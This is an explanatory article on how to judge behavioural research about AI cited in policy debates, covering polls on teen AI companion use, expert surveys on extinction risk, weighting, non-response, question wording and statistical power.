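# Evidence standards for behavioural research cited in AI policy debates

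## How surveys and experiments about AI become policy evidence

Behavioural research on artificial intelligence studies what people think of AI, how they use it, and whether using it or reading about it changes them. Universities, polling organisations, think tanks and campaign groups produce this research, mostly by questioning a sample of people and generalising to a whole population. Legislators, officials, companies and advocates then cite the results when they argue about laws. Evidence standards are the tests readers use to decide how much weight to give a study in such an argument.

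In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that AI SHARE, a database built by researchers at Purdue University, contains about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. It covers both plain surveys and experiments embedded in surveys. Dreksler and her co-authors knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and they warn that simple differences in terminology can produce very different answers. Advocates can therefore usually choose among several figures from different dates and different questions.

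### The designs and the claims

An opinion poll asks a sample of people the same questions at one point in time and reports the percentage who gave each answer. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

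In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts or questions. Half might read a paragraph about AI and job losses while the other half read nothing, and then everyone says whether they support a licensing law. Because chance alone decides who reads the paragraph, the two halves start out alike except for luck, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the paragraph. This is an advantage over a poll. The usual weakness is that people answer minutes after reading, so the experiment doesn't show whether their reaction lasts or affects a vote.

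A before-and-after survey asks the same question at two different times, ideally of the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, then interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July. This design can show that opinion changed but not why, because other events between the interviews could also have affected respondents' views.

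Small laboratory studies measure fewer people in more detail. Chow (2025) described a widely noticed example in *TIME* magazine. Researchers at MIT's Media Lab divided 54 people aged 18 to 39 into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google search, or with no tool, while an EEG (electrodes on the scalp) recorded activity across 32 regions of the brain. The ChatGPT group had the lowest brain engagement. *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025) reports that Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the work, released it before peer review because she feared that some policymaker would decide on "GPT kindergarten" within months. Her concern may be justified, but the study included no children.

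People use surveys and experiments about AI to support four kinds of claim. The simplest is how many people think or do something, which a good poll can support. The second is that one thing causes another, which requires comparing groups that differ only in the supposed cause. In practice, this means random assignment. The third is that groups differ, such as Democrats from Republicans or heavy users from non-users. This requires enough people in each group, which is much harder to achieve than enough people overall. The fourth is that something has no effect or has not changed, which writers often base only on a result that failed to reach statistical significance. Errors tend to arise when someone uses a study suited to one kind of claim to support another.

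### One survey on its way to the Senate

In April and May 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for children and campaigns on their safety online, surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. The survey defined these for respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The definition covered apps such as Character.AI and Replika. Common Sense Media's full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), shows that the survey also counted ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions, and told respondents to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions.

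Common Sense Media's press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. It added that over half used one at least a few times a month, about a third had done so for social interaction or relationships, and 80% prioritised real friendships. Michael Robb, the organisation's head of research, found the 72% so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he told Education Week (2025) that the true number was probably still large. James Steyer, the organisation's founder, expressed no such doubt in the release, where he spoke of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". Common Sense was by then backing legislation to ban companions for minors.

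Two months later, Mitchell Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that over half of young people interacted with "chatbots" at least a few times a month. His written testimony, Prinstein (2025), *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, cites the Common Sense release for this figure and misdates it to 2024. The survey had asked about "AI companions" and told teenagers to ignore homework helpers, which also count as chatbots. The figure therefore probably understates chatbot use, so the change in wording did little harm. Another passage in the testimony is worse. It says on one page that almost half of young children "already are relying on AI daily", and on the next that almost half "use AI voice assistants daily". The second description would include asking a kitchen speaker to play a song, which few readers would picture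 from the first.

On 28 October 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Senator Josh Hawley said, "More than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products," according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). He named no source, but the figure and the subject match the Common Sense survey. If that was his source, he changed teenagers aged 13 to 17 to children, "at least once" to "now using", and companions to chatbots in general. Becker's Behavioral Health broadened the claim further in *Senators introduce bill to ban AI chatbots for minors*, reporting that more than 70% of American children "are using AI tools". When the bill gained new cosponsors, Senator Peter Welch said that "nearly three-quarters of all young people" were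 turning to unregulated chatbots, according to Hawley's office's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*.

Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship", and that this was making them "more isolated and disconnected". In the Common Sense survey, about a third had used companions for any social purpose, a category that includes role-play and conversation practice. The survey also cannot support Murphy's claim that chatbots were causing isolation, because it was taken once and had no comparison group.

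A later survey by the same organisation partly shows how accurate the senators were. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had ever used an AI chatbot, including 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Hawley's number was therefore close to the share of children who have tried a chatbot, but it was a poor guide to the use of the product his bill would ban. On Murphy's point, the newer survey offers a correlation. Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The report suggests that lonely children may seek support from AI or that heavy use may displace healthier ways of coping, and does not choose between these explanations.

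The Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Nobody can say how much the 72% contributed. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, and their accounts did not depend on a survey. The first findings in the text of 

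 the bill itself, U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2025), are general statements that chatbots reach minors and can manipulate their emotions.

### What chance does to a number

None of these distortions came from a small sample. A survey of a thousand teenagers is large enough to estimate what share of teenagers have tried something. Chance is a separate source of error, and judging its size requires a few statistical terms.

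Sampling error is the gap between a sample's result and the true figure for the population that arises because the pollster reached some people and not others. Its typical size is the standard error. For a percentage from a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people sampled. With 1,000 people and an even split, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data at that level, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The margin of error is half the interval's width, which is 3.1 points in this example, so a result of 50% is compatible with true values from about 47% to 53%.

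Experiments compare averages, often on scales unfamiliar to outsiders, so researchers express the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of a modest d is about √(2/n). For 100 people per group that is √0.02, or 0.14, and the margin of error is 0.28. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a d of 0.28 equals 14 percentage points. An experiment with 200 participants, which many laboratories would consider a respectable number, can therefore fail to detect a text that shifts opinion by ten percentage points. If the three groups in the MIT study were equal, each had 18 people, and the standard error of a comparison between two groups would be 0.33. Recording 32 brain regions gives more detail about each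 writer but doesn't increase the number of writers, which is 54. Samples like these have low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero. By convention, a result is called statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Suppose the experiment with 100 people per group yields a d of 0.20. That is 1.4 standard errors from zero, which gives a p of about 0.16, so the result is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a substantial one.

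### Polls of different quality

The formula for a simple random sample understates the margin of error in real polls. The people who answer never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight the results, counting some answers more heavily than others, and this makes the estimates less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67, which means that its 1,320 summer interviews were about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample. Its stated margin of error, 3.48 points, accounts for this loss of precision.

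Campaign groups do not always adjust their margins of error for weighting. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned an online poll of 2,000 adults in September 2025. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives a margin of 2.19 points, exactly what the simple formula yields. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, weighted its sample, but its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also gives the simple formula's margin, 2.2 points. The table sets these beside Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) and a July 2026 telephone poll by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), whose interviewers call randomly generated numbers.

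| Poll | People interviewed | Stated margin (points) | Margin by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Labow for AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, July 2026 | 963 registered voters | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
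| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The two campaign polls appear more precise in the table than AP-NORC's, which interviewed more people, only because AP-NORC's margin of error includes a loss of precision that the others left out. No margin of error accounts for the wording of a question. Demand Progress asked whether AI could be dangerous "for instance by developing" weapons of mass destruction or blackmailing users, and 63% said yes. A question that includes frightening examples will draw more agreement than one that does not, however many people answer it.

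Good polls can still give different impressions of the same public. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February 2026 that 63% held that view and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64%, in September. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. An advocate could add these and announce that 77% want a brake on AI. The same poll found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Both sums are legitimate, but a citation that gives only the sum hides a difference that a legislator might care about.

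Quinnipiac also reported that the balance between people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their lives and those who expect the reverse was "little changed" since March. The Annenberg panel shows how much uncertainty such a phrase can hide. Between its two waves, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose by 11.8 points, with a confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. The standard error is about 2.5 points, and if opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large only a few times in a million. Over the same months, the share who expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative fell by 2.4 points, with an interval from −7.2 to +2.4 and a p-value of roughly 0.33. These data are compatible with a fall of seven points, which is a lot in politics. Only an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every change big enough to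 matter, could justify reporting that expectations had not changed.

When Annenberg looked only at the 1,241 people who answered both times, the interval for the data-center question narrowed to between 9.0 and 16.1, because differences between two sets of respondents no longer added noise.

### When a thousand people are too few

Whether a sample is large enough depends on the claim it is used to support. Writers drew several claims from AP-NORC's September poll. The finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly is secure. So is the gap between the parties, since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view, and a 22-point difference is far more than chance would produce in a poll of that size. Whether a majority of Republicans think so is less clear. In its May 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) reported a margin of error of 3.8 points for all 1,117 adults, 5.9 for the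 412 Republicans and 8.7 for the 219 independents and others. If Republicans made up the same share of the larger September sample, their margin would be between four and five points, and 54% could not be distinguished from an even split. The Associated Press story, which Fortune carried as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), more accurately described the figure as "about half of Republicans".

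Margins of error grow quickly when a survey compares groups. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people with opinion near an even split, the national percentage has a margin of 3.1 points. Splitting the sample into two equal groups gives a margin of 6.2 points on the gap between them. If half of each group then reads a text, the margin on the difference between the text's effects on the two groups is 12.4 points. Reducing that margin to 3.1 points would take 16,000 people.

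## Who answered and how the question was put

Interviewing more people reduces a poll's margin of error but leaves two other kinds of error. If the people who reply think differently from those who don't, a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what the first group thinks. And if a question's wording nudges people towards one answer, asking more people doesn't remove that bias.

### The claim about half of AI researchers

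Campaigners for slower AI development have repeated since 2023 that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. The figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. In the summer of 2022, Grace's team wrote to 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 162 people answered the question behind the claim. It asked how likely they thought it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the 162 answered 10%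 or higher.

The popular version leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive. It also relies on the version of the question that drew the highest answers. Another 149 researchers estimated the probability that AI advances in general would cause the same outcome, in a question that didn't mention losing control, and their median answer was 5%. However, 559 people answered a broader question about the long-run effects of very advanced AI, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" effects such as extinction. The "about half" figure therefore had some support beyond the 162.

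With 162 answers, the simple margin of error around 50% is 7.7 points. Grace's team greatly reduced this margin in October 2023 by writing to authors from six publication venues instead of two. Of 20,066 email addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The team asked about extreme outcomes in four ways.

| Outcome that researchers judged, 2023 | Answers | Share giving 10% or more |
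|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 38% |

Four times as many people answered the loss-of-control question in 2023 as in 2022, and the share giving at least a 10% chance was still about half, so the small 2022 sample had not been misleading about what this group of respondents thought. A fair summary of the 2023 survey is that 38% to 51% of the researchers who replied, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that nobody knows how much of that probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents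 wrote in other disasters, and Grace warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Citing the 2022 figure also leaves out two later waves. On the broad question, which had the most answers, the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The wider choice of venues doesn't seem to explain the fall, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the rest. AI Impacts published the 2024 wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The response rate also seems to have fallen. Grace mentions in the FAQ that "tens of thousands" did not take part in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8%, about half the 2023 rate.

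### What the missing 85% might have said

Non-response bias arises when people's decision to reply is related to the opinion that the survey measures. In 2023, 51% of those who answered the loss-of-control question gave a probability of 10% or more. The true share among all the researchers contacted could be anywhere from about 8%, if every non-respondent would have given less than 10%, to about 93%, if every non-respondent would have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the margin of error of 3.8 points for 661 answers does not cover non-response bias, because it is calculated as if non-respondents were a random subset of those contacted.

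The table shows how much response rates must have differed between groups for the survey result to be off by a given amount. For example, if only 30% of the contacted researchers would have said 10% or more, then for that group to make up 51% of respondents, 25.5% of them must have replied, compared with 10.5% of everyone else.

| True share who would say 10% or more | Response rate in that group | Response rate among the others | Ratio |
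|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19.1% | 12.3% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 25.5% | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 38.3% | 9.2% | 4.2 |

Ratios of about 1.6 do occur. Grace and her co-authors looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. These gaps probably had little effect on the results, because most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant association with people's answers about advanced AI. But the check covered only careers and demographics, and two researchers with the same job, age and country may still disagree about whether a survey on the future of AI is worth 15 minutes. The true share of worried researchers could easily be 40%, but a share of 20% would require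 them to have replied at four times the rate of the others, to an invitation that did not mention risk.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her for more work. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people and those eager to be heard. The citation counts support her about junior people, though Grace's team found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. A higher response rate could not have fixed Mitchell's other objection, that the six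 venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics, so many people who study AI's harms for a living were never invited.

A reader raised a broader objection in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary posted on a forum. The reader argued that many researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently than those who responded.

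AI Impacts replies that its invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and that few people left once they had seen the questions. It offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 left because of the questions and would have given less than 10%, counting them would lower the share giving at least 10% from 51% to about 43%, a noticeable drop that still leaves a large minority.

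Grace also reports that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and object to the way the survey treats it. For 2024 Grace added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Twelve used it, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

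The FAQ also argues that 15% is a normal response rate, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This defends the team's diligence, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. More than 15,000 of the people with working addresses never opened the survey. They could differ from those who did even without knowing that it asked about extinction, since somebody who regards predictions about AI as a waste of time has reason to delete an email asking for them. Grace suggests getting better evidence by paying some invitees much more than $50 and checking whether the additional participants answer differently.

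Surveys that reached different people have given different impressions. A team at University College London questioned over 4,000 researchers, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". According to AI Impacts, that survey had a response rate of 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations, and its organisers excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. It had more respondents than the 2023 survey but is weaker evidence of what the field thinks. A 2019 survey is harder for AI Impacts to dismiss. Its organisers wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences that Grace's team used in 2022, and 524 took part, a response rate of 20%. Their median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run effect was 2%, compared with 5% in every AI Impacts wave for which the figure has been reported.

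In 2023, 38% of 2,704 respondents, or just over 1,000 published AI researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to effects as bad as extinction. Grace's main argument for running the survey is that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about such things, and 1,000 researchers are enough to refute that, whatever the majority who didn't respond think. A legislator who wants to know what share of the field worries will have to accept a much wider range than the margin of error implies.

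### How 1,053 people can count as 400

Polls of the general public have even more trouble with non-response, and the weighting that pollsters use to correct for it can cost a great deal of precision. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a country but 80% of a sample of 1,000. The pollster gives each of the 800 graduates a weight of 0.5 and each of the 200 others a weight of 3. The weighted sample now has the right balance, but 200 people determine 60% of the result, and a few unusual individuals among them can move the national figure. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. A common approximation squares the sum of the weights and divides by the sum of the squared weights:

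n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,000, or 500, which is half the number of interviews.

In a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American advocacy group that favours regulation, weighting reduced the effective sample size by more than 60%, compared with about 40% in the Annenberg survey. AIPI questioned 1,053 people through web panels during the Biden presidency and reported a margin of error of 4.9 points. A simple random sample of 1,053 people would have a margin of 3.0 points, and a margin of 4.9 points corresponds to a simple random sample of only (0.98/0.049)² = 400 people. AIPI deserves some credit for publishing the larger margin, unlike Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute.

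In the AIPI poll, 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 53% agreed that they felt afraid of AI. Because the margin of error is larger here, at 4.9 points either way, an advocate can't claim a clear majority for either view. The 73% who agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves are a clear majority even with that margin.

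Weighting can only correct for the characteristics the pollster includes. AIPI weighted by education, gender, race, survey engagement and the 2020 election result, but not by age, so if its panels contained too many young people, the weighting might not have corrected this. The method also assumes that, within each category, people who answered resemble people who didn't. For example, non-graduates who take online surveys for small rewards have to represent non-graduates who never would. That assumption may be reasonable for a question about taxes, but it is more doubtful for one about technology, because everyone on a web panel is comfortable online.

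A margin of error does not mean quite the same thing for an opt-in panel, where people sign up for surveys, as it does for a random sample. Calculating it requires each person's probability of selection. Nobody knows this for volunteers, so pollsters usually start by treating it as equal for everyone. The resulting figure describes the error that chance would cause if the volunteers were a random sample of the public.

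### Bogus respondents and answers written by AI

Some members of opt-in panels answer surveys without giving their opinion. According to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, panel members earn a small reward for each survey, which gives both individuals and organisations a reason to complete as many as they can. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports Pew's estimate that such respondents make up between 4% and 7% of online opt-in polls. In a poll for *The Economist* by YouGov, which runs a large opt-in panel, 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% of young Americans when Pew asked a random sample.

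A few false answers distort a result most when the true figure is small, because many bogus respondents agree with whatever they see. Suppose 6% of a sample is bogus and always says yes. An opinion that half the public holds would come out at 53%, while an opinion that 2% hold would come out at about 8%, four times the true figure. False answers are therefore a bigger problem for claims about rare behaviour with AI, such as how many adults have fallen in love with a chatbot, than for claims about whether people want regulation. The error can also be concentrated in one group. If false answers explain the whole gap between 20% and 3% in the Holocaust question, about 18% of those who gave their age as under 30 must have been bogus.

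Pew tested three ways to remove these respondents. In November 2024 it ran an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults and checked each person using trap questions, an automated screening system sold by the panel supplier, and a voter file.

| Check | Passed | Share of 11,114 |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions | 9,151 | 82% |
| Automated screening | 5,745 | 52% |
| Match to a voter file | 3,977 | 36% |

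At least 3,400 respondents passed the trap questions but failed the automated screening, so either the traps miss many fake respondents or the screening rejects many genuine ones, and probably both happen to some extent. Checking respondents against voter files may exclude real people who have never registered or have recently moved. A pollster who does this could end up with a sample that is more honest but less representative of the country.

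Software that writes fluent English makes the traps easier to pass. Pew asked everyone in the survey what they would like politicians in Washington to know about their situation, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the answers into categories that included gibberish, non sequiturs and "probable AI". Signs of AI use included phrases such as "As an AI" and a formal style unlikely to come from a person filling in a form. Pew had first checked GPT-4o against 1,200 answers that people had coded by hand, and the two agreed on 89%. But Pew added the "probable AI" category after the human coders had finished, and it counted such answers as relevant in the check. The 89% therefore doesn't show how well the method detects AI. A fraudster who told a chatbot to write casually and make spelling mistakes might well avoid detection.

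Pew Research Center says AI-written fake responses threaten opt-in surveys but not its own, which recruit people at random and don't accept volunteers. Pew has an obvious interest in that argument, but the logic is sound. Random recruitment does not stop an invited person from pasting in a chatbot's answer, but it prevents one operator from joining a thousand times. Advocates who cite an online poll on AI can usually find out whether its respondents volunteered or were recruited at random, and disclosure rules for pollsters exist partly to make this possible.

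### The same people, at 50% and at 83%

Even when every respondent is real and the weights are right, a poll's result still depends on how the question was put. In the AIPI poll, the same 1,053 people were asked about one issue in several ways on the same day.

| What respondents judged | Cautious answer | Opposite answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 50% agreed | 33% disagreed | 17% not sure |
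| Progress should be going faster or going slower | 83% slower | 17% faster | not offered |
| More excited or more concerned about growth in AI | 58% concerned | 17% excited | 26% neutral |

The same sample gave both the 50% and the 83%, so the difference is not due to who answered. At least a third of the sample said that progress should be slower but did not agree that stopping or significantly slowing it would be good. Many of them may have wanted a slight slowdown, which is consistent with both answers. Others probably wanted no change and picked the nearer of two options, since the question behind the 83% offered neither "the current speed" nor "don't know". An advocate who wants the largest number would cite that question, which gave people the fewest ways to answer. In 2026 polls by Pew and AP-NORC, 63% and 64% said AI was advancing too quickly.

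The wording also changed how divided the parties looked. When asked about stopping or significantly slowing AI, 76% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats agreed, a gap of 33 points. When asked to choose between faster and slower, 90% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats chose slower. Margins of error are wide for subgroups of a sample this size, but a reporter could find a story about either partisan conflict or bipartisan agreement in the same data.

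AIPI gave an argument for each side before the choice in its policy questions. On open-source AI, meaning models whose code anyone can use and alter, it told people that supporters want the benefits spread among the public, then that opponents fear biological weapons and propaganda. Fifteen per cent wanted powerful models to be open, 56% did not, and 29% did not know. On a bill to make it illegal to export powerful models to China and other potential adversaries, 64% were in favour, 13% were against and 23% did not know. This design is fairer than that of the Demand Progress question, which had frightening examples on only one side. Order does not explain the results, because the cautious side came first in the export question and last in the open-source question, and had more support both times.

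Presenting both sides does not guarantee neutral choices, though. AIPI also asked whether regulation should focus on present or future threats, and summarised the case for each. The two options were "weaker but known threats", which 19% chose, and "more dangerous but unknown threats", which 53% chose. These labels assume that the unknown threats are more dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Most people who want regulators to deal with bias and misinformation do not think of these as the weaker threats, and respondents who doubted that the unknown threats were greater had no way to say so. The result shows what people prefer if they accept AIPI's description of the choice, so it is much less useful in a debate about whether that description is right.

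Between 23% and 30% of respondents answered "don't know" on cloud computing, exports, open-source models and future threats, after reading a paragraph written to inform them. If AIPI had not offered that option, they would have had to pick a side. Support for the export ban was 64% among all respondents and 83% among those who took a position.

### When wording matters and when it doesn't

In polls like AIPI's, two questions get different answers, but the questions usually differ in several ways at once. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to random halves of a sample. Grace's team did this repeatedly with AI researchers, who ought to be harder to sway than most people.

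The 2023 survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked when it would be feasible. Half the respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible by certain fixed dates. Anyone with a settled view should produce the same forecast either way, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's implied 34 years. The reported forecast, which combined both groups, was a 50% chance by 2047.

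A larger difference appeared when Grace's team asked about jobs instead of tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for every task (2047), although an occupation is made up largely of tasks. The team says it doesn't know why. Before the occupation question, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have reminded them how much each job involves. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone arguing for urgent laws can cite 2047 and an opponent can cite 2116, though both dates come from the same group of researchers surveyed in the same month.

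Critics of the survey also claim that its wording inflates the fear of extinction. Dietterich complained that some questions told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. He is right that this matters. If a researcher gives a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, the overall chance of disaster is 5%, and a campaigner who quotes the 10% without the assumption doubles it. But only one of the four questions about extreme outcomes included the assumption, and it had the smallest share of respondents giving a chance of 10% or more, so the assumption can't explain the higher shares for the other three.

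Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, said the survey encouraged speculation without specifying how extinction would happen. The results suggest that naming a mechanism might raise the estimates. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in general. Yet 51% of those asked about the narrower event gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about the broader one. The two groups were different people, and chance would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in eleven, so this is only weak evidence. If the effect is real, a specific story makes disaster easier to imagine, which would be a reason to be more wary of estimates given in response to vivid descriptions.

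A more worrying result comes from a 2023 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace's paper discusses. When they showed college graduates the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk from AI came out nearly a million times lower. A fall of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. AI Impacts answers that researchers are used to numbers, that somebody with a tiny probability in mind would type 0 or 1 rather than 5, and that those who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. These replies are sensible and make it unlikely that the 5% is a mere slip. Showing the lightning example to a random half of respondents in the next wave would settle the question better than argument.

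Changing the wording doesn't always change the answers. In 2023 Grace's team asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety and gave half the respondents an additional example of such research, about bias in AI systems. The answers didn't change, even though the example might have appealed to researchers who care about present harms and distrust talk of extinction. Overall, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. Small changes in a question seem to have little effect on opinions people have already formed, but a large effect on numbers they make up on the spot, such as a probability of extinction or a date decades away.

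Even a stable answer can mislead when a campaigner cites it alone. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, and 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. A company lobbyist could quote both figures as accurately as a campaigner quotes the 51%.

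*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace's team asked researchers what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress. Researchers may well have become more worried after three years of rapid advances. But the older question offered the current speed as an answer, told people to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, and asked about optimism instead of policy. The gap between the two results therefore reflects the different questions as well as any change in opinion.

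## Low statistical power and exaggerated effects

Random assignment removes much of the problem with skewed samples, because both halves of the sample are skewed in the same way. But an experiment compares two averages, each with its own sampling error, and the difference between them is often only a few percentage points, so detecting it takes far more people than a poll needs.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

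Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect exists, and the smallest effect for which a study has that much power is its minimum detectable effect. Its formula follows from two facts about the normal distribution. An estimate is significant at the 5% level when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates also scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of estimates to clear the line at 1.96, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. With n people in each of two equal groups, the standard error of d is about √(2/n), so:

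minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives about 15.7/d² people per group. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

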